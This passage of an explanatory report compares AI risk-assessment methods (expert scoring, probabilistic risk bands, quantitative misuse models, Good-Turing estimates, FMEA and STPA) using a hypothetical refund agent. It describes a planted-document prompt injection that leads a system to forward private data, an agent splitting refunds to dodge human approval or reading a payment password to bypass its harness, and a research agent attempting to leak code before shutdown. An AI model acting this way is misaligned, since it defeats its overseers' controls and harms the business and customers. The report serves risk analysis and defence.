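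Some qualities are harder to judge consistently than others. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five raters scored 252 answers about diabetic kidney disease. They agreed well on safety, with a kappa of 0.854. For accuracy, a single rater's score had a reliability of 0.647, where 1 means that scores differ only because the answers differ. Averaging the five raters' scores raised the reliability to 0.902.

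An FMEA team has a harder task than these raters, who had a finished answer to judge. The team must imagine the wrong text before judging its severity, and two members may imagine different texts. It must also score occurrence and detection, which the raters did not have to do. A shop that wants more consistent severity scores could collect real wrong replies, have several people score each one and average their scores.

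### Probability bands for harm to society

Some researchers also use expert judgement to study much larger risks. In 2017 the risk analysts Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published an early example, a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than humans. They mapped the combinations of events that could lead to the catastrophe and the points where people could intervene, to provide a foundation for later estimates.

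Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a complete procedure for general-purpose AI systems, with a workbook to fill in. The assessor starts from a list of the system's aspects, which fall into four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry
- affordances, meaning what the system's surroundings allow it to do, such as use the internet
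- impact domains, the parts of society or nature that could suffer

For each aspect, the assessor asks what harm would become possible if that aspect reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. This includes harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something nobody wants, and harm from incompetence.

The assessor then traces a pathway from the aspect to the harm. In one example, an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions among the files an AI system searches. The system finds the document during a routine query, follows the instructions and forwards private data to a stranger. The assessor can work forwards from the system or backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree, and estimates a probability for each step given the ones before it:

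P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse)

Test results can inform experts' estimates. If testers got past a safety filter on 30% of their attempts, the assessor can use that as partial evidence for the probability of one step.

The final estimates are bands rather than exact figures. Most likelihood bands cover a factor of ten. The six severity levels start at one death or $10 million in damage and end at 500 million deaths. Each threshold is 20 to about 140 times higher than the one below. A table converts each pair of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. The last column below multiplies the lowest probability in the band by the lowest number of deaths.

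| Scenario | Probability | Deaths | Risk level | Minimum expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, lowest severity | At least 1 in 10 | At least 1 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Very rare, highest severity | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | At least 500 million | 6 | 5 |

The rare catastrophe ranks higher, which seems right given its expected number of deaths. Risk priority numbers could easily reverse the order. If detection scores are equal, a failure with severity 10 and occurrence 1 gets half the risk priority number of one with severity 2 and occurrence 10.

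Bands discourage false precision, but the uncertainty grows with each step in a pathway. If each of three steps has a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the pathway has a probability between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, which spans three bands. The published scales also contain mistakes. They have no level for probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, and the threshold for lost jobs falls from 12 million at severity level 4 to 15,000 at level 5.

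When several scenarios concern the same group of aspects, the summary shows only the highest risk level. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, they keep the highest well-justified estimate. These rules prevent averaging from hiding a high estimate. But the highest of many uncertain estimates tends to be too high, so a team that examines 100 scenarios will probably report a higher level than one that examines ten. The summary also shows the same result for ten separate scenarios at level 6 as for one.

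Wisakanto and colleagues require assessors to record the evidence, assumptions and doubts behind every estimate, and how much the result would change if a critical assumption were wrong, because they don't expect the numbers to be perfectly reproducible. They also acknowledge that people are poor at telling small probabilities apart. They defend the method as "a mediocre answer to the right question", which they prefer to a precise answer to a narrower one.

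### SaferAI's method

Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) want more specific results, such as the probability that damage in a year will exceed a given sum. They developed their method, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, on cyberattacks that use language models. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies it to nine kinds of attack.

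The analysts first choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. Their example has 560 combinations, of which they keep a few that are plausible and representative. They then split each scenario into numbers that somebody can estimate:

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

Next they estimate these numbers for a world without AI, and again for a world in which attackers have a model of a given ability. The difference between the two estimates is the risk that AI adds.

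The same arithmetic applies to the refund agent. Suppose fraudsters start using an AI image generator to fake photos of broken goods. The figures here are invented for illustration.

| Quantity | Without the generator | With the generator | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 times |
| Attempts per fraudster | 5 | 20 | 4 times |
| Chance that the photo is convincing | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 times |
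| Chance that the shop pays, given a convincing photo | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| Chance that the fraudster keeps the money | 0.8 | 0.8 | None |
| Loss per successful fraud | $100 | $100 | None |
| **Annual loss** | **$800** | **$14,400** | **18 times** |

In the table, better fakes triple the loss, but more attempts per fraudster quadruple it, so the shop might start by limiting claims per customer.

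Murray and colleagues get their estimates from the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first makes estimates alone. The group then discusses them, the experts revise their figures, and the analysts combine the results. For every quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. This format counteracts the tendency to be too sure of a single number.

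The analysts use benchmarks to link the estimates to a model's ability. For example, they ask the experts how likely a criminal group would be to develop a piece of malware if a certain coding task were the hardest its model could reliably solve. They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty and plot the answers as a curve. When a new model comes out, the analysts can use its benchmark score to read an estimate off the curve without going back to the experts. This saves work, because experts can spend up to a month working part-time on a single risk model.

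To test whether a reviewer would notice bad estimates, the researchers gave a cybersecurity expert twelve baseline probabilities and the reasons for them. They had deliberately falsified three of the probabilities, and the expert objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring, but one expert's reaction to three false values doesn't show that the other nine were accurate.

They also tried replacing the experts with a language model that played five cybersecurity specialists. When the model based its estimates on two benchmarks of similar skills, the results differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. This small difference shows that the estimates were consistent, but not that they were accurate. Five roles played by one model may also make the same mistakes, as the agents in Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment did.

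### From ranges to a forecast

Murray and colleagues combine the estimates in a Bayesian network that contains small fault trees. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws one value for each uncertain quantity from the experts' ranges, calculates the annual harm, and repeats this many times.

In the fraud example, suppose an expert gives these ranges for the world with the image generator:

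| Quantity | Lowest | Best guess | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters per year | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| Attempts per fraudster | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Chance that the photo is convincing | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If all three quantities took their lowest values, the annual loss would be $1,800. If all took their highest, it would be $86,400. Both extremes are unlikely if the quantities vary independently. With a standard bell-like distribution over each range, 90% of the simulated losses would lie between roughly $7,500 and $30,000. The average would be about $16,900, which is higher than the $14,400 from the best guesses because two of the ranges extend further above the best guess than below it.

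But the three quantities may not be independent. If fakes become more convincing, word will spread and more fraudsters will try. If all three always rose and fell together, the 90% range would widen to roughly $4,400 to $46,500. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out a similar link, between the chance that an attack succeeds and the number of attackers.

Taking all the values in each draw from the same expert preserves one kind of dependence. Suppose two experts estimate an attack with three steps. One gives each step a probability of 0.1 and the other gives each step 0.5. Their overall estimates are 0.001 and 0.125, which average 0.063. Averaging the experts at each step first would give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027, which is less than half as much and no longer reflects that one expert is worried about every step.

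The ranges describe uncertainty about averages, not variation between individual attacks. Murray and colleagues therefore expect the method to underestimate risk when a few very large losses make up much of the total, and recommend modelling those losses separately.

### Checking a forecast without outcomes

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues discussed both methods in their account of a workshop with 22 experts. Murray and Wisakanto co-wrote the account, so it is not an outside review, but the group openly discusses the methods' weaknesses.

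The main argument for explicit numbers is that they can be shown to be wrong. A warning that image generators will "significantly" increase fraud is compatible with almost any outcome, but a forecast of an 18-fold increase would be wrong if the shop's losses stayed near $800. The owner would then know that at least one line of the table is wrong and could look for it. Jackson and colleagues add that building a risk model is useful even before anyone enters a number, because people have to state their assumptions and can see where evidence is missing.

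The shop will know its losses after a year, but nobody can check a forecast of a catastrophe that way. No such catastrophe has occurred, and the forecast is meant to help prevent one. Cyberattacks do happen, but sources differ widely on the damage, and incident records often omit whether the attackers used AI. As more attackers adopt AI, there will also be fewer attacks without it to compare against, so the difference it makes will become harder to measure.

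Participants proposed partial checks. Analysts can vary each input and see whether the conclusions still hold. They can also test a single step, for instance by giving novices a hacking task and letting only some of them use a language model. These checks can expose a fragile or mistaken part of the risk model, but they can't confirm the total risk estimate.

Adding detail to a risk model does not necessarily improve it. Workshop participants warned that detail can give a false sense of accuracy when the inputs are poor. A risk model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten quantities has 45. Most current risk models treat all their quantities as independent, although a language model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Modelling these links requires further estimates, which may be as uncertain as the original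 ones.

Jackson and colleagues see the reliance on experts partly as a substitute for better tests. Where a test is possible, it should replace expert judgement. The shop doesn't need to ask a panel how often its agent accepts convincing fake photos, because it can submit 300 of them and count how many the agent accepts.

How accurate an estimate has to be depends on its use. Many current risk models cover only a few scenarios, so participants thought their results might be lower bounds on the risk. A lower bound may be enough to compare two safeguards, but not to show that a risk is below an acceptable threshold. In the fraud example, halving the attempts per fraudster halves the loss whether there are 15 fraudsters or 60, so the owner can choose that measure without knowing how many there are. Promising an insurer that losses will stay below $30,000 would require much more confidence in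 every line of the estimate.

Participants also recommended recording the assumptions behind each number and revising the number when an assumption fails, as well as on fixed dates. For example, next to the 0.6 for convincing photos, the shop could note that claims require one still picture. If the shop starts asking for a video, or image generators become much better, the owner will know which estimate to revise.

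## How much a list of failure modes leaves out

An FMEA scores the failures that somebody wrote down, and a fault tree combines the events that somebody thought of. Vesely and colleagues admitted in 1981 that no such list is complete, but analysts could usually assume that the missing failures added little. For language models, several researchers doubt this. The strongest version of their argument has three steps:

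1. A model's tasks and inputs are open-ended, so nobody can bound the number of ways it can fail.
2. A capable model can create new ways to fail while it operates, so a list that was complete yesterday may not be complete today.
3. A risk calculated from an incomplete list is too low, and nobody knows by how much.

*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) gives the conventional definition of risk as R = Σ f × c, where f is the yearly frequency of each harmful event and c is its cost. Every event the analyst forgets removes a positive term from the sum, which lowers the calculated risk. Jackson and colleagues add that there is no objective criterion for deciding when a set of scenarios is large enough.

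### Open-ended tasks

*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) states the first step formally. A team might use a calculator to remedy arithmetic errors and a format checker to remedy malformed output. If new tasks keep producing failures that need a different remedy, no finite set of remedies will cover every failure mode. This result doesn't rule out covering nearly all the failures that occur, because the uncovered modes may be very rare.

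Arbuzov and colleagues point out that no deployed system faces every possible task. They define a "patch" as a deployment with fixed kinds of task, formats, users, knowledge sources, standards of success, rules and length of work, over a stated period. They expect a short list of recurring failures within a patch. One study they cite sorted the errors of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories. In another, two error types made up 86% of the failures of 14 models on the programming benchmark HumanEval.

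The second figure is less impressive than it looks because one of the two types is "AssertionError", the error a Python test raises when a program returns the wrong answer. This category covers almost any mistake in reasoning, so we can learn little from its size about how many different mistakes there were. Arbuzov and colleagues themselves call published categories a noisy stand-in for the underlying modes, and they treat the short list as a modelling assumption.

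But a category that broad can still help someone design a barrier. The payment table, for instance, covers every possible wrong call, although the causes are unlimited. So the first step of the argument holds for causes and for the agent's replies, which have no such table, but not for effects at a narrow interface.

The harness can limit the size of the effects as well as their number. If the payment tool caps payouts at $1,000 a day, the shop can't lose more than that through the tool, whatever misled the model. An agent that can run any command on the shop's server has no comparable limit.

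### New failure paths during operation

Wisakanto and colleagues argue that AI systems can "actively generate novel failure paths" that are missing from standard event diagrams. They compare the analyst's task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Developers change a model's behaviour through further training and new releases, and an advanced AI may change its own behaviour. A model may also meet its objective in a way its designers did not foresee.

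New releases are the easier problem, since the shop can keep one version in service and repeat its tests before switching. It is harder to deal with an unchanged version that finds a way around a barrier. Suppose the shop's instructions tell the agent to settle complaints quickly. A single $450 refund waits a day for a person's approval, but three payments of $150 go through immediately. An agent that splits the refund has found a new path around the approval step, although the three calls still fit the rows of the payment table.

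The failure mode table still applies to a model that searches for gaps in the barriers, but the fault tree's probabilities don't, because the shop measured its barriers against ordinary mistakes. In the refund tree, 60% of forbidden refunds were small enough to skip approval. If the agent splits every large refund into small ones, all of them skip it. The probability that the barriers let a forbidden refund through, assuming the model errs, then rises from 0.062 to 0.1. If the agent also learns which claims get past the rule check, that probability could approach 1.

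A fixed limit on total payments works better here because it counts the three payments together, but only if the agent cannot get around it. An agent that can read the payment password and run its own code could pay customers without going through the harness. The second step of the argument is therefore strong for agents with broad tools and much weaker for agents that can make only a few fixed calls. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate this step with a hypothetical case, so it is unclear how often such paths appear in practice.

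Some failure paths that look new have only been overlooked. Split payments are an example, because human employees have long divided bills to avoid approval limits. Wisakanto and colleagues separate such risks, which people understand but have failed to notice, from risks that nobody has noticed or understood. For the first kind, they recommend monitoring, testing and a critical review of assumptions. For the second, they recommend continued exploration and a buffer in the risk estimate, but the size of the buffer is again a matter of judgement.

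### Narrowing the uses

Another way to shorten the list is to restrict what the system is for. Khlaaf borrows the idea of an *operational design domain* from automated driving, where it means the conditions in which the designers intend a vehicle to work. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm.

For AI systems, Khlaaf's description covers the application, the people involved and their roles, the components and interfaces through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at stake. The assessor has to consider every category, even those that seem to pose no risk. Each intended use needs its own assessment. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general.

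The shop could restrict its agent to requests about household goods ordered in the past year by customers with an account, and send all other requests to a person. The analyst could then leave stolen accounts at other shops, disputes over medical devices and many other cases off the list of failure modes. But the shop still has to enforce these limits. Code can check an order's date and category, but it can't reliably tell when a customer requesting a refund is also asking whether a cracked kettle is safe.

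General-purpose agents are difficult to analyze because users decide what to use them for after release. Khlaaf calls evaluating general models without a defined domain intractable because they have so many applications, and lists 17 example areas, from law to human health. An assistant with a browser, an email account and the ability to run code can work in all of these areas, and sometimes in several during one task. For example, arranging a patient's trip to a hospital abroad involves health, transport and finance. The developer could forbid most of these uses, but customers buy such an agent because it can do many kinds of work.

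Owners of general agents can restrict permissions more easily than topics. An assistant that can draft emails but not send them can't email a false promise to a customer, whatever the subject. It can still give its own user bad advice, so the list of harms it could cause through text is still open-ended.

### Estimating the share of unseen failures

The third step of the argument applies to only some probabilities. The shop estimates M, the chance that the model proposes a forbidden refund, by counting such proposals in tests. The count includes failures whose cause nobody has named, so M does not depend on a complete list. An analyst who instead adds up separate probabilities for fake photos, forwarded emails and misread prices will get a total that is too low.

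A rule from statistics gives an idea of how much such a list leaves out. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War. Suppose the shop has collected 500 failures and sorted them into types, and 15 of the types occurred only once. The Good-Turing rule estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new type as

f₁ / n = 15 / 500 = 3%,

where f₁ is the number of types seen once and n is the number of failures. To see why, consider the most recent failure. If the failures arrived in random order, it could be any of the 500 with equal probability. Its type was new at the time only if it was one of the 15 that occurred once. The chance that the latest failure was new was therefore 3%, and the chance for the next one should be about the same.

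In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought the rule into software testing, using a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of altered inputs to other software to make it crash. Böhme treated each input as an animal caught in a rainforest, and the path it took through the program's code as the animal's species. After 12 hours of testing a library for image files, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred only once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was about 0.8 in a million.

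The fuzzer had found no crashes, so any crash would have been a new kind of event. The chance of a crash could therefore be no higher than the chance of a new kind of event. If the inputs are independent, though, the simpler 3/n formula for a test without failures gives a bound about 30 times lower. The Good-Turing rule is more useful when failures do occur and the analyst wants to know whether the list covers them.

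The number of missing types can be large even if their combined share of failures is small. Ecologists estimate it as roughly f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of types seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. If five of the shop's types occurred twice, about 22 types are still missing, although together they cause only 3% of failures. These estimates are unreliable. Böhme's figures imply a total of about 6,370 paths after 12 hours of fuzzing, but about 5,200 after 24 hours. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and seemed to have nearly all of them, so the first estimate was too high and the second too low.

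### Applications to language models

Researchers have used the rule on language models mostly for other purposes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) relates a model's false statements to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a refined version to estimate how many theorems a model could state but has not yet produced.

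In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a list of failure types from 3,211 failed debates between agents. To check the list, three annotators who had not seen it described what went wrong in each of 200 failed debates. Of the errors they identified, 98.1% fitted a broad category and 93.4% fitted a detailed type. The detailed types therefore missed 6.6% of the errors the annotators noticed, even though the debates came from the collection used to build the list.

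Finding the missing modes could be easy or practically impossible, depending on how quickly new ones turn up. Arbuzov and colleagues postulate that the number of known modes grows at most with the logarithm of the number of failures. With their planning value, finding five more modes takes about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many. Doubling a list of 17 modes would take roughly 10,000 times as many. But if the number of modes grows with the square root of the number of failures, as vocabulary roughly does in a growing collection of texts, doubling the list takes only four times as many. Arbuzov and colleagues say that no one has yet tested which is right by counting how many modes turn up within one fixed deployment as the number of failures grows.

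### Where the estimate fails

The shop would need many failures to get a useful estimate of how much its list leaves out. If the agent proposes a forbidden refund on 2% of requests, collecting 500 failures would take about 25,000 requests, or about two years of business. With only 20 failures, eight of them the only ones of their type, the estimated chance that the next failure is of a type not on the list is 40%.

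An estimate based on 500 failures still has a wide margin of error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a guarantee that holds for any mix of failure types, but at 95% confidence it allows an error of up to 23 percentage points for a sample of this size. The typical error is much smaller. Böhme cites a result that puts it below 4.5 points, though that bound is still larger than the 3% estimate itself.

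The rule also requires the chance of each type to stay the same. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied fuzzers that build on their own discoveries, which makes some errors more likely to appear as testing continues. The usual estimates were far too low, and a tester who relied on them might stop orders of magnitude too early. Fraudsters who learn from each other's successes would similarly make the shop's estimate too low. Like any estimate from tests, the rule covers only the kinds of input the tests can produce.

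A more basic difficulty is that the estimate depends on what people count as a type. If the shop sorts its 500 failures by guide word, every row will probably contain many failures and the estimate will be zero. If it sorts them by the customer's exact wording, every failure is unique and the estimate is 100%. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. They first distinguished 14 activities, then added sensor tilt and movement intensity, which produced 78 combinations and a larger share of rarely seen ones. With still finer distinctions, about 95% of the data fell into combinations with fewer than five examples.

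The choice of categories can itself produce a finding. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes a test of twelve models in eleven languages. One failure mode, in which a model notices part of a problem and then drops it, seemed to dominate everywhere. The researchers traced this to their measuring method, because two or more categories applied to 50.1% of the failures. Some of the supposed reasoning failures were correct solutions to a different problem, because the translation had left out an important clause.

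The shop can make the types less arbitrary by sorting failures by the repair they need. Two failures belong to one type if the same change to the harness or prompt would prevent both. The estimate of 3% then means about one failure in 33 will need a repair the shop has not yet considered.

The estimate also goes wrong when types overlap, because one failed run can reveal several new types at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a program whose hundredth test run enters a long, unexplored branch. The number of code blocks seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so f₁/n becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain anything seen only once. Three of the 100 runs do, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this method reduced the median error to a fifth of what it had been. If the shop's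 15 rare types came from only nine failed requests, the same correction would lower its estimate from 3% to 1.8%.

Finally, the rule ignores severity. The unseen 3% could be misspelt names or advice that kills somebody. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each state by its consequences, which is possible when the unseen states combine known factors, such as a familiar activity with an unusual sensor position, but not when nobody has imagined the failure.

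For payments, a limit in the harness can replace the missing weight. In a month of 1,000 requests, the shop expects 20 forbidden proposals, and 3% of those, or 0.6, would be of a new type. If the tool can't pay more than $500 per request, unseen types cost the shop at most $300 a month on average, even if every other barrier misses them. This partly answers the third step of the argument, because the shop now has a rough figure for what its list leaves out. It has no such figure for the agent's replies, because nothing limits the harm one reply can do.

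### Designs that need no complete list

Engineers have long protected systems against events they could not list. Gutfraind and Bier draw on a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from nuclear engineering, medicine, finance and other fields, and apply it to systems built on language models. Many of the strategies can be used without estimating the probability of each hazard. The table shows four of them adapted to the refund agent.

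| Strategy | How it works | Possible use in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Builders make an elevator stronger than its expected load requires | Set the daily payment limit well below the loss that the shop could survive |
| Compartments | A firebreak keeps a fire from spreading | Pay refunds from a separate account that holds one day's money |
| Fail-safe default | After an anomaly, the system goes into a safe state | Send the request to a person if any check or record is missing |
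| Layered defence | Several different barriers cover for one another | Combine the rule check with an audit that uses bank records |

Measures like the separate account can work where a list fails, because a designer who knows what to protect can use them without predicting the threats. The account limits the loss from fake photos and split payments. It also limits the loss from an agent that has stolen the payment password, provided the password opens only that account.

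The strategies also have gaps. A fail-safe default acts only if something detects the anomaly, and a fluent false statement may trigger nothing. It also needs a safe state to fall back on. Having a person review a refund only delays it, but an agent that controls a chemical process may have no action that is always safe, including stopping.

There is little evidence of how well the catalogue works. Gutfraind and Bier report one study that used it to look for ways to reduce false answers from a system that searches a knowledge base. The reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and another 31% had already come up or were in use. These figures reflect the reviewers' opinions of usefulness and don't measure how many false answers the strategies prevented. Gutfraind and Bier also had a language model match strategies to projects, and found its raw suggestions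 usually infeasible or too complex, though some were interesting.

Safeguards can also cause failures. Gutfraind and Bier warn that overlapping safety systems add cost and complexity and can introduce new failure modes, as happened in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. If a bad batch of kettles means 40 customers are each owed $60, the shop's $1,000 daily limit lets the tool pay the first 16 and makes it refuse the other 24. A fraudster who files claims early in the morning could use up the limit before any honest customer gets a refund.

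The analyst should therefore give the limit its own row in the FMEA, with "blocks a valid refund" as the failure mode. The limit is a few lines of ordinary code, so the analyst can work out when it will block a valid refund, but can't work out when the model will make the mistakes the limit is meant to contain. Gutfraind and Bier list FMEA and fault trees among the methods for this kind of work, and expect analysts to rely more on probabilities as data accumulates.

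## Accidents in which no component fails

The daily payment limit protects the shop against failures that nobody listed. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson raises a different objection to FMEA and fault trees, which would apply even if the list of failures were complete. An accident can happen while every part meets its specification, because the parts interact in a way that nobody planned. An analyst who starts by asking how each part can fail is then looking for a failed part when the cause is the interaction between working ones.

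The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A local rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off, as cars do on a ferry. The devices disabled the rental cars on board, although no part of any car had failed. Nobody could drive the cars ashore, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

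Software contributed to the loss of the Mars Polar Lander by following requirements that were wrong. Sensors on the spacecraft's legs were supposed to signal touchdown so that the software could shut down the descent engines. The legs were also expected to produce false signals as they unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software treated a false signal as a touchdown and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Thomas, in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, calls such cases component interaction accidents.

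Leveson traces the problem to the habit of examining parts separately and combining the results. This works for some properties, such as weight, because an object weighs as much as its parts combined. For safety, it works only if the parts behave the same way alone as in the system, and if feedback loops and other indirect interactions don't matter. Leveson accepts that these assumptions were accurate enough for older electromechanical systems, but considers them much less reliable for software-heavy systems.

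### A superseded procedure

Pan and colleagues describe a similar accident with a language model. A maintenance assistant retrieves a procedure that the company has since replaced, and the model presents it as current. A technician follows it and does the wrong thing, although no single component appears to have failed.

Suppose the search tool is specified to return the document that best matches the question. The model's job is to summarise that document, and the technician's job is to follow the assistant's instructions. All three do their jobs, so an FMEA with one row for each has no failure to record.

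If the specification says that the search tool must return the *current* procedure, the tool has failed and the FMEA needs a row for it. The AI-FMEA that Pan and colleagues propose would also catch part of the problem, because it lists the reuse of stale information as a warning sign and recommends checking where a statement comes from. Leveson's objection is therefore strongest when the specification has a gap. An FMEA compares each part's output with the required output, so if nobody wrote down that the procedure must be current, the analyst has no requirement to check it against.

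### The four steps of STPA

Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. A controller is a person, program or organisation that gives commands to something else and receives information back. The analyst looks for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, whether or not anything has broken. The analysis has four steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people involved will not accept, such as lost money. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under the worst conditions. One hazard for the shop is that a customer receives more than the shop owes.
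2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of the commands each controller gives and the information it receives. The model sends payment calls to the payment tool, for example, and receives the order record.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. For each command, the analyst asks in which situations giving it, or not giving it, would lead to a hazard.
4. Find the loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a safe command might not take effect.

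Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components in hazards. For example, "a customer receives more than the shop owes" is a better hazard than "the rule check fails" because it doesn't commit the analyst to one cause at the start.

In the last step, the analyst pays particular attention to the controller's process model, which is its information about the state of what it controls. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) diagrams the Mars lander accident this way. The sensors sent a touchdown signal, the software's process model changed to "on the ground", and the software gave a command that would have been correct if the lander had been on the ground.

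A controller's process model can be wrong because information is false, late, misread or never received. A language model's process model depends heavily on the text the harness supplies. If the maintenance assistant's search results don't show whether a procedure is still valid, the assistant lacks information it needs. The company could correct this by adding each document's status to the results, without changing the language model.

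### STPA on the payment call

In the third step, the analyst checks each command against four types of unsafe control action. For the refund agent's payment call, they give the following results:

| Type | Unsafe payment call |
|---|---|
| Not given | The shop owes a refund, but the model makes no call |
| Given | The customer has no valid claim, the amount or order is wrong, the shop has already paid, or the warehouse has already sent a replacement |
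| Given too early, too late or out of order | The model makes the call before the customer has sent a photo |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Not applicable, because the call is a single event |

The last type applies to commands with a duration, such as pressing a car's brakes.

Most of these entries match rows in the FMEA's payment table. For instance, both methods find the call that comes before the photo, and they lead to the same repair.

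Suppose customers can also report broken goods on the shop's website, and a warehouse program then sends a new item automatically. A customer reports a cracked kettle there, and later sends the agent a photo and asks for a refund. The agent pays $60. The customer now has both the money and a new kettle, although the warehouse program followed its rule and the agent followed the refund policy, which doesn't mention replacements.

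The payment table has no row for this, because the call is correct under the policy. The refund agent's fault tree would miss it too, since its top event is a refund that the policy forbids. An analyst using STPA finds it because the hazard concerns what the customer receives from the shop as a whole. The control structure also shows two controllers that handle the same claim without exchanging information, which Leveson and Thomas warn can cause coordination problems.

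The analyst still has to include the warehouse program in the diagram. Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", but that claim covers only the ways a command can be unsafe, not the situations in which a payment would be wrong.

### Comparisons of the two methods

According to Leveson and Thomas, in every comparison so far STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, and took less time and money. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) points out that people involved in developing STPA carried out earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. Its own comparison found the two methods more evenly matched.

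Researchers used STPA and FMEA to analyse a car system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. One researcher applied STPA first. A colleague who had not reviewed those results then carried out an FMEA from the same documents. The two analyses took roughly the same time, and STPA identified 22 hazards and FMEA 21.

Sulaman and colleagues report that 13 hazards were common to both methods, nine were unique to STPA and eight were unique to FMEA. In their table of matches, however, 11 STPA hazards have no match, which also fits the percentages in the paper. The counts differ because two STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each, so the 13 shared FMEA hazards correspond to only 11 from STPA.

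Each method missed a substantial part of what the other found. FMEA missed a false collision signal that makes the car brake unnecessarily. It did identify an attacker who imitates a measuring device and a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, both of which STPA missed. The failure to switch tied for the highest risk priority number in the FMEA, making it one of the most urgent entries.

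The results give Leveson's argument some support. The researchers classified 18% of the hazards that only STPA found as problems of interaction between components, and none of those that only FMEA found. But 27% of the hazards that both methods found also involved interactions, so FMEA found some interaction problems too. STPA's clearest advantage was in the causes it identified, which were more detailed and more often included delayed or missing messages.

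Each method had only one analyst, so the study can't show whether the lists differed because of the methods or the people who used them. The system was also fairly simple, with little human involvement, and neither analyst found a hazard caused by human error.

### What practitioners thought

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews about the two methods with 30people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with the participant for ten minutes. The interviewer alternated which method came first from one interview to the next.

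Participants thought both methods would bring useful structure to their work. They found it easy to name failure modes for an FMEA but doubted they could name them all. Some saw no obvious way to divide a large model into separate functions. Many thought FMEA needed a deeper understanding of the people and setting around a system than the method provides.

Participants liked that STPA begins with the people affected and what they could lose, but expected it to require more training and more cooperation between teams. One ethicist warned that a diagram of control loops has to use crude substitutes for social relationships. Participants also questioned how either method would work for a general-purpose model with many uses or no defined use.

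These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, who talked through how they might apply the methods but did not complete an analysis. The interviews also left too little time for useful comments on STPA's loss scenarios. The study shows what might help or hinder adoption, but it can't establish which method finds more hazards.

### STPA on AI systems

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA in detail to a hypothetical language-model agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. The control structure includes human reviewers and the team that can shut the agent down, as well as the software around the model.

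One unsafe control action is shutting the agent down too late. In the loss scenario, the team notices an attempted leak but lets the agent continue because the company wants to finish an important project, and the security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown. In another scenario, an ordinary software bug prevents a command from clearing the agent's memory, and the rest of the system receives no feedback that the command failed.

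An FMEA of the software could easily include the memory bug. It would be less likely to include the delayed shutdown, because the shutdown mechanism works and the cause is a conflict between two departments. But Mylius does not claim that only STPA could find these causes, and did not carry out an FMEA for comparison. Mylius compared the paper's findings with an existing safety argument for the same scenario, which was not intended to be exhaustive.

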